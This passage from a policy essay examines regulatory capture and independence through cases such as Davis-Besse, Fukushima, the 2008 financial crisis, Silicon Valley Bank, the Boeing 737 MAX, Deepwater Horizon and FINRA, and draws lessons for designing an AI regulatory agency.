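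The commissioners rejected nearly all of this. As chairman, Meserve (2003) replied in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse* that four of the five findings were "unjustified, unfair, and misleading". He accepted only that the staff should have documented the decision sooner and pinned down FirstEnergy's measures. He pointed out that the relevant experts had unanimously found no significant safety concern, and that the cracks turned out to be about the size they had predicted. Nobody at the NRC knew about the corrosion when it allowed the delay. GAO found no records that would confirm or refute the charge about money.

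Meserve's defence of the staff's judgement on cracks is fairly strong. It is a weaker defence of the NRC's ability to prevent rare disasters, because the staff estimated the danger from the cracks correctly but missed the larger danger from the hole growing beside them. NRC's *Final Precursor Analysis* (2005) put the added chance of core damage during the year before the discovery at about 1 in 170. That figure also includes two unrelated faults in the emergency cooling system, so it is not directly comparable with the 2001 estimate. For the hole and cracks alone, the added chance was still more than 1 in 10,000.

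No election or minister played a part in this dispute. The NRC's independence from politicians did not protect it from its own habit of trusting a company with good grades, or from a standard of proof that favoured leaving the plant open. In 1998, however, Senator Pete Domenici, whose subcommittee controlled the NRC's budget, had threatened heavy budget cuts unless the agency eased its treatment of plant owners. He later took credit for the reforms that followed, including the new inspection system.

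The burden of proof may be the most useful detail for an AI agency. An agency that had to prove a model was dangerous before stopping its release would face the same Catch-22, especially if only the developer could run the decisive tests. A law requiring the developer to prove safety would avoid this, but it would also block some safe models.

### New rules after Fukushima

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut the power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. The NRC responded much faster than it had responded to corroded reactor lids. Within a year it ordered every American plant to prepare for a long loss of power, with portable pumps and generators on site and more equipment ready at two national depots. It also ordered water gauges for spent fuel pools, and stronger vents for reactors of a design similar to Fukushima's. All the affected plants had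 complied by mid-2019.

The NRC's commissioners disagreed about floods and earthquakes. The NRC had told plant owners to recalculate these hazards with modern methods, and some plants faced worse floods or earthquakes than their designers had assumed. In 2016 the NRC's staff drafted a rule that would have required every plant's emergency plan to cover the recalculated hazards. Morgan Lewis' *Commissioners Disagree on Final Rulemaking in Response to Fukushima Accident* (2019) traces the steps that led to the draft.

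On 24 January 2019 the NRC's commissioners voted three to two to approve the rule without a general requirement for plants to address the new hazards, as Power Magazine reported in *NRC Greenlights Final Rule Governing Nuclear Plant Mitigation of Severe Events*. The majority held that such a requirement was not needed for adequate protection, so the NRC would consider the new hazards plant by plant, under the cost test. The published rule, *Mitigation of Beyond-Design-Basis Events* (2019), mostly made the earlier orders permanent.

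The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Guts a Critical Safety Regulation* (2019) blamed the commission's Republican majority. Two senators also complained, according to the trade newsletter Exchange Monitor, although they conceded that most of the industry had already dealt with the problem. Elected politicians were pressing an independent body to be stricter about a rare danger, the opposite of what the case for insulation predicts. The senators risked little, since they did not have to pay for the repairs or answer for higher electricity bills. As with central bank governors, the choice of commissioners seems to have mattered, even though nobody had been dismissed.

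### The charge of too much caution

Critics of safety agencies often complain that they are too cautious. Officials who approve a reactor that melts down will face an inquiry, but if they delay a safe one for five years, the people who breathe more coal smoke in the meantime will never know whom to blame. Electoral pressure gives voters with high electricity bills a way to complain, but an insulated agency can ignore them more easily.

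The harm from delay can be large. Markandya and Wilkinson (2007), in *Electricity generation and health*, estimated that air pollution from European coal plants killed about 24.5 people for every terawatt-hour of electricity, and pollution from gas plants about 2.8. A large reactor produces about 8 terawatt-hours a year, so a year's delay would cause roughly 200 deaths if coal filled the gap and about 20 if gas did. By comparison, a reactor that just meets the NRC's target would cause an expected one death a year, even if every case of core damage killed 10,000 people, far more than Three Mile Island did.

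This is a strong argument against extreme caution, but it counts against the NRC only if the agency was a main reason companies did not build reactors and cheaper supervision would have kept the risk about as low.

The evidence on the first point is mixed. Critics note that hardly any reactors that began licensing under the NRC have been completed. The two best-known are Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia, whose owners applied for a licence in 2008, received it in 2012 and started commercial operation in 2023 and 2024. Licensing took about four years and construction over a decade, during which the reactors' designer went bankrupt and the cost more than doubled. Utilities were already cancelling orders in the 1970s, before the Three Mile Island accident, as growth in electricity demand slowed and interest rates rose.

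*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) attributes more than half of the rise in American nuclear construction costs between 1976 and 1987 to costs outside the reactor hardware, such as supervising workers. The cost of the containment building, the thick shell around a reactor, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of that increase. Some of the supervision may also be a response to regulation, because rules that require more paperwork and inspection also require more supervisors. Regulation was probably a substantial cause of the rise in costs, but not the main one.

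NuScale, which designed a small reactor, says it spent more than $500 million preparing its application, and the NRC took about six years, until January 2023, to fully certify the design. That is a heavy burden for a newcomer, even though some of the money paid for engineering any buyer would have wanted. But the first planned plant was cancelled ten months after certification because the expected price of its electricity had risen and too few towns had signed up to buy it.

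There is no good evidence on whether looser supervision would have been as safe. The low accident rate could mean that the rules work or that they are stricter than necessary.

The two criticisms of the NRC can both be right, because a regulator can be too lenient with existing plants and too strict with new ones. Davis-Besse was already running, and each week offline would have cost its owner millions of dollars. A company with a new design also loses money while it waits, but it has no customers yet who would lose electricity, and the NRC can keep a reactor unbuilt without having to prove anything. An AI agency could likewise be slow to license a new developer's model and reluctant to withdraw one that hospitals already use.

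### The commission since 2025

In May 2025, President Trump acted on the complaint about caution by issuing Executive Order 14300. In it, he accused the NRC of guarding against remote risks without considering the drawbacks of doing so. He ordered the agency to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months and to finish a complete revision of its rules by November 2026.

The executive order now requires the NRC to consider the benefits of nuclear power to the economy and national security in licensing, alongside safety, health and the environment. The NRC is also rewriting staff performance plans to match. When Congress failed to pass a budget in autumn 2025, the NRC's *Overview of Reactor Vessel Head Degradation* carried a notice that normal operations had stopped, but that work under the executive order would continue along with critical safety functions.

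In June 2025 Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic member and former chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, without giving a reason. The law that created the commission allowed commissioners to be removed only for cause. A commissioner who votes to delay a project the president favours now has to consider that she could lose her job.

The NRC has worked faster since. In December 2025, its staff finished the safety review of a reactor that TerraPower wants to build in Wyoming, after about 18 months instead of the planned 27. It is too early to tell whether they removed unnecessary delay or weakened safety. The NRC's annual ratings cannot settle this either, because Davis-Besse had top marks while its reactor lid was corroding. For 2025, 90 of the 95 reactors were in the best of five categories (Nuclear Engineering International, *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*), and the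 other five were in the second (Davies 2026, *NRC Annual Assessment Places 5 of 95 US Reactors in Second Performance*).

The Atomic Energy Commission, the predecessor of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), had to both promote and regulate nuclear power. Critics attacked this dual role sharply, and the NRC was set up in 1975 with safety as its main focus (Schaefer 2002, *Regulating the NRC*). The old commissioners also had legal protection against dismissal, so their difficulty came from the mandate. Separating the two roles did not prevent a serious fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in the NRC's first year or the Three Mile Island accident four years later.

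A mandate to weigh benefits can be reasonable, since delay can cause many deaths. But under such a mandate, as under a broad AI mandate, it is hard to tell whether a regulator has judged carefully or given in to pressure.

### Bank supervisors before 2008

Independent bank supervisors faced a rare disaster in the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, and official inquiries in the United States and Europe found that they had performed badly.

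In 2004, the United States Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began a voluntary programme to supervise the country's five largest independent investment banks at group level. One of them, Bear Stearns, had assets of about 33 times its own capital, and many of those assets were tied to mortgages. It met the programme's capital and liquidity requirements when it collapsed in March 2008, which suggests that the requirements themselves were inadequate. The SEC's inspector general reported that September that staff had seen numerous warning signs, including the concentration in mortgages, but had not made the bank reduce its risks. The SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, closed the programme the day after the report and said that voluntary regulation did not work.

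The Federal Reserve is more independent than the SEC, and it alone had legal power to set mortgage standards for the whole industry. Congress gave it that power in 1994, but it did not issue broad rules against reckless lending until July 2008. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up, called this a "pivotal failure" in its 2011 report. These dates are not in dispute, but the commission's general account of the crisis is, since its six Democratic appointees signed the report and its four Republican appointees dissented.

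After 1997, Britain moved bank supervision to a single independent body, the Financial Services Authority (FSA). The mortgage bank Northern Rock got most of its money through short-term borrowing from other financial firms. After that borrowing dried up, customers queued outside its branches in September 2007 to withdraw their savings. The House of Commons Treasury Committee reported in *The run on the Rock* (2008) that the FSA had last fully assessed the bank in early 2006 and planned the next full assessment for three years later. In June 2007 the FSA allowed Northern Rock to hold less capital, and the bank used this to announce a 30% rise in its dividend seven weeks before the run.

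The FSA's 2011 report on the failure of the Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS), which needed £45.5 billion from the government, admits that only a handful of staff supervised one of the world's largest banks and that they paid too little attention to its capital and funding. The report also describes sustained political pressure on the FSA to be "light touch" and keep London competitive. The FSA's leaders thought that if they had demanded more capital in 2006, banks and politicians would have accused them of harming the City. The FSA was judging itself and had a reason to share the blame, but ministers' speeches from those years support its account of the pressure.

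Neither country's politicians did better. In 2000 Congress barred regulators from overseeing most trading in private derivatives, the contracts that later helped spread the crisis. Supervisors had enough job security to disagree with ministers, but they did not want to, because most elected officials and independent supervisors in those years believed that banks and markets would control their own risks.

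### Stress tests and the failure of Silicon Valley Bank

Supervisors responded to the crisis with stress tests, in which they invent a severe recession, estimate each bank's losses in it and check whether the bank would have enough capital left. In the first public tests, in 2009, the Federal Reserve and other agencies tested the 19 largest American bank groups and told 10 of them to add a total of about $75 billion in capital. Congress then made the tests a regular requirement.

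A stress test gives supervisors a reason to act in good years, when no bank is losing money and nobody can point to a victim. It also reduces the Davis-Besse problem, because the bank must pass the test and the supervisor does not have to prove that a crisis is coming. Its weakness is that supervisors have to anticipate the right disaster.

Britain also created the Financial Policy Committee at the Bank of England, which gained its full powers in 2013 and looks for dangers to the financial system as a whole. It can make banks build up extra capital in good times and let them use it in bad ones. In March 2020, as Covid spread, it cut this extra requirement from 1% to zero, which the Bank said would support up to £190 billion of lending. No large British bank failed, but the government was also guaranteeing loans and paying wages, so it is unclear how much the committee's decision helped.

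The committee was less successful with pension funds. In 2018 it examined funds that had borrowed to invest in British government bonds and might need cash quickly if bond prices fell. In September 2022 the government of Liz Truss announced large tax cuts without saying how it would pay for them, and bond prices fell further and faster than the funds had prepared for. The Bank of England bought £19.3 billion of bonds to stop the downward spiral in prices. Independent officials had seen the danger four years earlier but had not imagined a large enough shock, and the committee could only make recommendations about pension funds, which another regulator supervised.

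Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology companies in California, failed in March 2023. Its assets had tripled between 2019 and 2021, and it had put much of the money into long-term bonds that lost value when interest rates rose. Customers withdrew $42 billion on 9 March and tried to withdraw another $100 billion the next day. Regulators closed the bank that day.

The Federal Reserve published a review, led by its head of supervision, Michael Barr, within seven weeks of Silicon Valley Bank's failure. The review blamed the bank's managers first, but it also found that Federal Reserve supervisors had not appreciated how vulnerable the bank was as it grew and had been slow to make it fix the problems they found. The bank had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings when it failed, about three times the usual number for similar banks. Staff had intended to lower its rating for managing interest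 rate risk, but it failed before they finished.

Staff told the reviewers they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher standard of proof before drawing a conclusion. The inspector general had found something very similar at the NRC twenty years earlier.

After Congress loosened the rules for medium-sized banks in 2018, the Federal Reserve loosened them further than the law required, and Silicon Valley Bank failed before its first stress test, which was due in 2024. The test might not have helped, since the main scenario for 2022 had short-term interest rates staying near zero. In his review, Barr was judging changes made by a predecessor from the other party, Randal Quarles, who denied that they had weakened supervision. The review is more persuasive on the supervisors' own delays, because there Barr was criticising the department he ran, and he published the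 confidential letters that prove the delays.

### Officials and politicians on the same problem

None of these cases shows what ministers would have done in the regulators' place. A fair comparison requires ministers and regulators who faced the same danger at about the same time, and only a few such cases exist.

Cracked reactor lids allow a comparison between regulators with different degrees of independence. In the 1990s, France began requiring thorough inspections of the lids' tubes, with the insulation removed, at every refuelling stop. Where inspectors found signs of cracking, they returned more often, and because frequent inspections were expensive, the plants' owner replaced the lids. The French safety authority was then a department under government ministers and became legally independent only in 2006. Plants in Japan, whose regulator belonged to the ministry promoting nuclear power,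 replaced the lids they considered most vulnerable before finding any cracks. Both systems were less independent than the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, yet they acted on this problem well before it did. France also had an advantage unrelated to ministerial control, because a single state-owned company ran all its reactors and could spread the cost of new lids across them. The Japanese system, despite its early action on lids, left Fukushima exposed to the tsunami.

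German politicians reacted strongly to the Fukushima disaster. Angela Merkel's government had extended the working lives of the country's reactors in 2010, but after the accident it ordered the oldest ones offline, less than two weeks before an important state election, and then decided to close them all by 2022. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2022) estimates that this cost the country billions of euros a year, mainly through deaths caused by pollution from the coal plants that replaced the reactors. The NRC responded to the same accident by requiring American plants to add pumps, gauges and vents, and it let them keep running. Judging by the evidence on air pollution, this was a much better response. But opposition to nuclear power was older and stronger in Germany than in the United States, so an independent German agency might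 have lost its powers if it had done the same.

The cleanest comparison of regulators comes from ordinary banking. Many state-chartered American banks are examined on a fixed schedule, alternately by the state's banking department and by a federal regulator, either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) compared the grades that the two gave to the same bank. Because the schedule was fixed, neither the banks nor the regulators could choose who did each examination.

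Federal examiners lowered a bank's grade almost twice as often as state examiners did. Where state examiners were more lenient relative to federal ones, more banks failed and the failures cost more. State examiners gave more weight to the local economy and, to some extent, had fewer resources. State banking departments usually answer to a governor, who has reason to worry about local jobs and credit. Distance from that pressure seems to have made federal supervision tougher and, in this case, better. But small banks fail often enough for examiners to learn what a failing bank looks like, and an AI agency could not learn about catastrophes that way.

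## Evidence on capture of regulators by industry

Agarwal and colleagues found that state bank examiners were more lenient than federal ones. Their 2012 working paper listed capture by the industry among the reasons why some states were more lenient than others. In the 2013 version, they found no support for corruption, including the hope of a later job at a bank, and instead attributed the differences to the local economy and regulators' resources.

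Researchers comparing state and federal bank examiners had unusually good data. American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?* describes the sample as state-chartered banks with assets under $10 billion between 1996 and 2010, which examiners visited every 12 or 18 months. The difference between examiners appeared in the banks' accounts as well as their grades, since banks reported more bad loans and higher capital ratios under federal examiners. Researchers can change their minds about capture even with data like these, so the question is unlikely to be settled quickly for an AI agency that makes a few decisions a year.

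### How companies win regulators over

The economist George Stigler gave the best-known account of how an industry gets the regulation it wants in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). Suppose a safety rule would cost each of three AI developers $1 billion a year and be worth $10 a year to each of 340 million Americans. The public would gain $3.4 billion and the companies would lose $3 billion, so the rule is worth having. But each company could sensibly spend hundreds of millions of dollars to stop the rule, while hardly anyone would give up an afternoon to defend $10.

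Stigler tested this idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Trucks competed with trains mainly over short distances, so railways faced the most competition in states where the average rail journey was short. For every extra 100 miles in that average, the limit for four-wheel trucks was about 2,900 pounds higher, after allowing for farm trucks and road quality. His second test, on when states began licensing occupations such as barbers, gave much weaker results. ProMarket's fifty-year review of Stigler's article says he overclaims when he writes that industries acquire regulation "as a rule".

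In Stigler's account, an industry gives political parties votes and money, and the parties give it the rules it wants. He therefore advised changing the political support behind a commission and rewarding its members for something other than serving the industry. A long, secure term of office does part of this.

Companies can also influence officials by hiring them later. An official who wants such a job may go easy on a future employer, or may be tough to show her skill. *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015) followed 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 accounting cases. Lawyers who left for firms that defend clients against the SEC had, on average, been tougher, recovering more of investors' losses and naming the chief executive as a defendant more often. *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi,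 2014) found that more bank supervisors left for private jobs when enforcement was intense. This suggests that banks hired them for their understanding of complicated rules, not to repay favours.

Patent examiners behaved differently from the lawyers. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann 2018) found that American examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them and to other likely employers. Later inventors cited these patents less, which suggests they were of lower quality. The two groups may differ because a lawyer shows her skill by winning cases, while few people notice when an examiner approves one application too many. It is hard to say which group an official who licensed AI models would resemble, because journalists and rival companies would study her few decisions closely, but outsiders mostly could not see the evidence behind them.

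Regulators also depend on companies for facts, so a company that controls the evidence may be able to influence them without offering anyone a job. Cutting off contact would be a poor solution. *Regulatory Capture and Quality* presents a formal model in which the best regulator is generally one that industry can influence to some degree, because contact with industry can improve the rules.

A shared outlook is the hardest kind of influence to observe. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, the law professor James Kwak argues that the financial industry won over federal agencies before 2008 partly by convincing them that deregulation was good for the public. According to ProMarket, he thinks regulators more readily accept the views of people they see as part of their own group or as having higher status. *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (Kwak 2016) concedes that this is difficult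 to prove, because every regulatory decision has several possible causes and nobody collects data on social ties such as how many regulators' children go to school with lobbyists' children.

### Telling capture from honest agreement

A regulator who sides with a company may simply think the company is right. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, therefore ask anyone who alleges capture to give an account of the public interest that others could dispute, show that policy moved away from it and toward what the industry wanted, and show that the industry intended this shift and did enough to plausibly explain a good part of it.

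If an AI agency approves a model after months of lobbying by its developer, the approval alone does not prove capture, because the model may be safe. A critic could first show that the model fell short of the agency's published safety standard. An earlier draft refusing the licence, together with a log of meetings held between the draft and the final decision, would then be fairly strong evidence about why the agency approved it. In the Davis-Besse case, the regulator had drafted an order to shut the plant, but no record could confirm or refute the charge that it withheld the order because of the owner's costs.

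The New Rambler's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* calls Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture exceptionally demanding. Carpenter and Moss say the Civil Aeronautics Board comes closest to meeting it. According to Stigler, the board had not let in a single new major airline since 1938, but Carpenter and Moss find proof of the industry's role elusive even there. Their test protects honest regulators from loose accusations, but a captured regulator could usually avoid being found captured under it. It suits scholars better than a legislature deciding which safeguards to write into a law.

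*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) distinguishes weak capture from strong capture. Under weak capture, the public is still better off than it would be with no regulation. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation or with a new regulator.

Stigler worried mainly about industries that use rules to keep out competitors. Carpenter and Moss think most recent suspicions of capture concern companies that get rules weakened, which they call corrosive capture. AI developers could want either, since an expensive licence would burden small rivals and a lenient test would let everyone sell sooner.

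### Japan's regulator inside the ministry

Until 2012 Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency belonged to the economy ministry, which also promoted nuclear power, and officials moved between regulating the industry and promoting it. An independent commission set up by parliament concluded in 2012 that the power companies had captured their regulators, and it called the Fukushima accident man-made.

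The cooling at Fukushima failed because the plant lost electrical power. In the early 1990s the Nuclear Safety Commission, an advisory body separate from Japan's safety agency, considered whether to require plants to withstand a long power cut. It asked the power companies to draft reasons for not requiring this, and left its guidelines unchanged. After the attacks of September 2001, American officials told the safety agency about new precautions for plants that lost power and normal cooling, but the agency did not pass these on to the companies.

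Another episode fits the idea of capture less well, because the regulator was prompting the company. Chubu Electric said in 2011 that the agency had asked it to recruit people to put favourable questions at a 2007 public meeting. The ministry wanted nuclear power as much as the industry did, and it would probably have been a lenient supervisor even if no company had lobbied it.

In September 2012 Japan replaced the agency with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, whose five commissioners are appointed with parliament's consent and serve five-year terms. The law also barred staff, in principle, from returning to ministries that promote nuclear power. The new body has been much stricter. It required every reactor to meet new standards before restarting, and only 14 had restarted by the end of 2025, although lawsuits, local opposition and owners' decisions to close old plants also limited the number.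 In November 2024 it refused a restart for the first time, at Tsuruga 2, because it could not rule out an active fault under the reactor.

The separation has been harder to maintain in practice. In 2022 the authority's staff met economy ministry officials privately about letting reactors run beyond 60 years, before the commissioners had discussed the subject. The commissioners approved the change in February 2023 by four votes to one.

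### Boeing's employees at the aviation regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies American aircraft, and in 1996 Congress largely removed its duty to promote aviation. It has too few engineers to check everything itself, so it authorises employees of aircraft makers to do some of the work. By November 2016 Boeing's staff were responsible for 79 of the 91 certification plans for the 737 MAX, according to the transport department's inspector general.

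The Boeing 737 MAX had new software, called MCAS, that could push the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when the software activated by mistake, and judged that the result would have been catastrophic. A US House committee reported in 2020 that four Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about the test and did not tell the agency. Boeing later made the software more powerful, and FAA officials who did not know this agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

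After the first 737 MAX crash, in October 2018, the FAA estimated that without a fix the plane could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. It sent pilots a warning and let the plane fly while Boeing worked on the software. The second crash came in March 2019, and the two crashes killed 346 people.

Boeing deceived the FAA more than it captured it, and in 2021 it agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge over what its pilots had told the agency. But deception was easy because Boeing's own employees did some of the FAA's work. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the responding employees who did this work perceived undue pressure. Congress had been asking the FAA to delegate more, most recently in a law that took effect less than a month before the first 737 MAX crash. A longer term for the head of the FAA would not have helped much. In 2020 Congress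 required the FAA to approve the individuals who act for it and banned companies from interfering with their work.

Most tests of advanced AI models also take place inside the companies that build them. An agency that relied on those tests would need similar protections for the testers, including a way to report directly to the agency without telling a manager.

### The offshore drilling service

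The Minerals Management Service, part of the US Interior Department, sold oil companies the right to drill at sea, collected royalties from them and inspected their rigs. In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 workers and started the largest marine oil spill in American history.

The president's commission on the Deepwater Horizon spill concluded in 2011 that the Minerals Management Service had put revenue ahead of safety. The service had fewer than 70 inspectors for about 3,000 offshore facilities in the Gulf. For almost twenty years it had considered requiring companies to adopt formal safety management systems, while the industry argued for a voluntary scheme. The Interior Department issued the requirement in October 2010, six months after the explosion. The service also had no rule on the pressure test that the crew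 misread in the last hours before the blowout. The department's inspector general found that an inspector had examined a company's platforms four times while negotiating for a job with it.

In "Captured by Disaster?", a chapter of Carpenter and Moss's book, Christopher Carrigan doubts that capture explains the Minerals Management Service's failure before the 2010 Deepwater Horizon spill. He argues that Congress and successive presidents wanted more oil and more royalties, and the service delivered both. If he is right, insulation from politicians might have helped, because the pressure to neglect safety came from them as well as from the oil companies. By October 2011 the government had split the service into separate bodies for revenue, leasing and safety, but all three stayed in the Interior Department.

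### Independence from politicians and from industry

A statute can protect officials from ministers and still leave them dependent on the companies they supervise. The table compares regulators on both points.

| Regulator | Protection from politicians | Distance from the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Japan's nuclear agency before 2012 | None; it belonged to the ministry promoting nuclear power | Little; officials sought companies' help in making the case for nuclear power |
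| US offshore drilling service before 2010 | None; its department wanted the revenue | Little; it had few inspectors and deferred to industry on safety systems |
| FAA during the 737 MAX approval | Some; its head has a five-year term | Little; Boeing staff did most of the checks |
| US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 2001 | Strong in law | Little at Davis-Besse, where it trusted the owner's good grades |
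| French nuclear safety authority in the 1990s | None; it was under ministers | Enough to insist on expensive inspections |

Protection from politicians helps when a company uses politicians to reach its regulator. In 1987 five US senators met bank regulators about Lincoln Savings, whose owner, Charles Keating, had raised about $1.3 million for the senators' campaigns and causes. The regulators' San Francisco office wanted to seize Lincoln, but the agency's new chairman in Washington took the case away from that office. Lincoln failed in 1989 at a cost to taxpayers of about $3 billion. The senators could not dismiss the regulators but pressured them anyway, though the pressure would probably have been worse without legal independence.

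Insulating an agency from politics can also make capture easier. Carpenter and Moss point out that voters have not approved the change when an agency quietly weakens its own rules, and think this often happens because the regulator has become more independent of the legislature. The studies of elected utility regulators are consistent with this, since consumers did better where they elected the regulators.

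Whether insulating an agency from politicians reduces or increases industry influence depends on what politicians would do if they could interfere. Insulation improves safety if they would mostly pass on the industry's demands, but if they would mostly pass on the public's complaints, it leaves the agency hearing mainly from companies. American officials blocked Anthropic's model in 2026 and then reversed the decision after private talks, so a legislature designing an AI agency cannot safely assume either. It would need separate safeguards against industry influence, whatever rules it sets for dismissing the agency's officials.

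### How well the remedies work

Of the reforms meant to limit capture, separating safety regulation from industry promotion has the best support. Japan's new nuclear authority has refused requests that its predecessor would probably have granted, and the change costs little. But separation may not be enough, since the FAA had largely lost its duty to promote aviation more than twenty years before the 737 MAX crashes.

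Both taxes and fees can give funders power over an agency. A legislature that controls the budget can threaten to cut it, as Senator Domenici did with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and a large company that pays fees can gain similar power. The Office of Thrift Supervision, which oversaw American savings banks, was funded by fees from the banks it supervised, and Washington Mutual supplied 12% to 15% of its revenue between 2003 and 2008. Savings banks could also change regulators by changing their legal form, taking their fees with them. Washington Mutual failed in September 2008, the largest bank failure in American history, and Congress abolished the office two years later. If three developers of equal size funded an AI agency, each would supply a third of its revenue.

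Conditions attached to fees matter too. American drug companies have paid for part of the Food and Drug Administration's reviews since 1992, in return for deadlines. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter et al., 2012) found that approvals clustered just before the deadlines, and that drugs approved then had more safety problems later. A levy that the legislature fixes by formula for several years, with no promises about speed, would avoid most of this problem.

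Cooling-off periods, which ban officials from joining the industry for a period after they leave office, have mixed effects. They would restrain a patent examiner who hopes for an industry job, but they would also discourage ambitious lawyers like those who were tough at the SEC. In AI, the same few companies employ many of the experts, so a broad ban could leave the agency without good applicants. A narrower rule could bar officials for two years from joining any company whose model they had ruled on, and pay them for any work they lost.

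Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, in *Responsive Regulation* (1992), proposed that a public-interest group see everything the regulator sees, take part in its negotiations with the company, and have the same power to sue as the regulator if the regulator failed to act. The regulator could still cooperate with responsible companies but could not quietly forgive bad ones. Companies might then try to win over the group as well, so Ayres and Braithwaite wanted groups to compete for the role.

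This would be awkward for AI because some evidence, such as a model's answers to questions about making a pathogen, is too dangerous to share widely. The group would need security clearance, and Congress would have to choose among groups with very different views of AI. Carpenter and Moss note that activists who value safety more than the public does could also capture a regulator.

### Self-regulation in finance

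Some proposals would have the AI industry fund and staff its own regulator, modeled on FINRA. The government has repeatedly had to correct such bodies. According to the Cato Institute, gaps in their performance led Congress in 1975 to give the SEC more power over their rules and disciplinary decisions.

The clearest failure involved Nasdaq, the electronic stock market. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz reported that dealers almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar for 70 of the 100 heavily traded shares they examined. Prices moved in steps of an eighth, so this kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, at investors' expense. FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, owned the market and policed its dealers, and it had the same ordinary price data in which Christie and Schultz found the pattern. In 1996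 the SEC censured the association for failing to enforce the rules against dealers, and the association agreed to spend another $100 million on enforcement over five years.

FINRA's record on individual brokers is mixed. In *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, Egan, Matvos and Seru (2019) found that 7% of American financial advisers had a record of misconduct, and about a third of those were repeat offenders. About half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44% of those were working in the industry again within a year. FINRA deserves some credit for publishing the records that made the study possible.

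FINRA has recently lightened its supervision. FinTech Global's *FINRA loosens grip as deregulation push accelerates* describes some firms moving from an examination every four years to one every six. At a House hearing in March 2026, an investor advocate called FINRA's rewriting of its rulebook a "path towards securities industry appeasement", according to ThinkAdvisor's *FINRA's Rulebook Revamp Takes a Beating at House Hearing* (2026). Witnesses generally wanted FINRA to stay independent but with closer SEC oversight.

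Public regulators have failed badly too. The SEC received six substantial complaints about Bernard Madoff over 16 years and still missed his fraud. The record doesn't show that government agencies always do better than self-regulators, but it suggests that self-regulators need a public body above them with its own access to the data and the power to overrule them.

Graham Steele, a fellow at the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, warns in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...* (2026) against a system that locks in a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense. He accepts that self-regulation can be "a small part of a broader regulatory framework", as quoted in the institute's *The Art of Evading Regulation* (2026). Noah (2026), in the New Republic article *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, calls President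 Trump a fool for saying that AI needs no regulation, but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the solution.

The worry about capture is well founded, since Stigler's theory predicts that established companies will welcome rules that burden newcomers. But keeping the companies at a distance doesn't give the government people who understand AI models.

### Few companies, scarce experts and borrowed access

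FINRA oversees more than 3,200 firms. It can discipline one of them without losing much money or expertise, and other firms gain when it removes a dishonest competitor. Only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models, so nearly every important rule from an AI regulator would affect companies whose employees its staff know personally. Small groups also organise more easily, and Stigler thought that more concentrated industries can spend more on lobbying.

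One advantage of having only a few developers is that they compete fiercely, and each would gain if the agency caught a rival breaking the rules. This helps the agency with violations that rivals can detect, but does little to protect a test that all the developers want relaxed.

The second difficulty is expertise. The law professor Kevin Frazier thinks that existing government systems can neither detect the risks of advanced models nor judge whether developers' safeguards are good enough (his paper is summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny*, 2026). In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2023) propose that the government require AI companies to buy supervision from private regulators. When they wrote this, Gillian Hadfield was affiliated with OpenAI and Jack Clark worked at Anthropic. Those ties do not make the proposal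 wrong, but they show how hard it is to find expert advice that is independent of the industry.

AI companies also decide how much access outsiders get to their models. At a summit in Britain in November 2023, leading developers agreed that governments should be able to test models before release. Politico reported the following April that most of them had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute that access. An agency that needs the companies' permission to test models has reason to avoid offending them, even if nobody offers its staff jobs or threatens its budget.

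Academics can test a model once it is on sale, much as Christie and Schultz could study share prices, but they cannot test one that a company uses only internally. A legal right to examine those internal models would make the agency less dependent on the company's goodwill, though the agency would still need the company's engineers to explain much of what it found.

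## The record of national risk offices, chief risk officers and watchdogs

A national risk office only advises, so companies have little reason to capture it. But ministers can ignore, underfund or close it. Many governments prefer not to create one. Britain has been debating a detailed proposal for one since 2021.

### A chief risk officer for the British government

In *Future Proof*, Ord, Mercer and colleagues (2021) urged the British government to prepare for disasters at least as bad as Covid. They estimated that Covid cost Britain more than £300 billion in 2020 alone, and thought that spending tens of millions could achieve a great deal.

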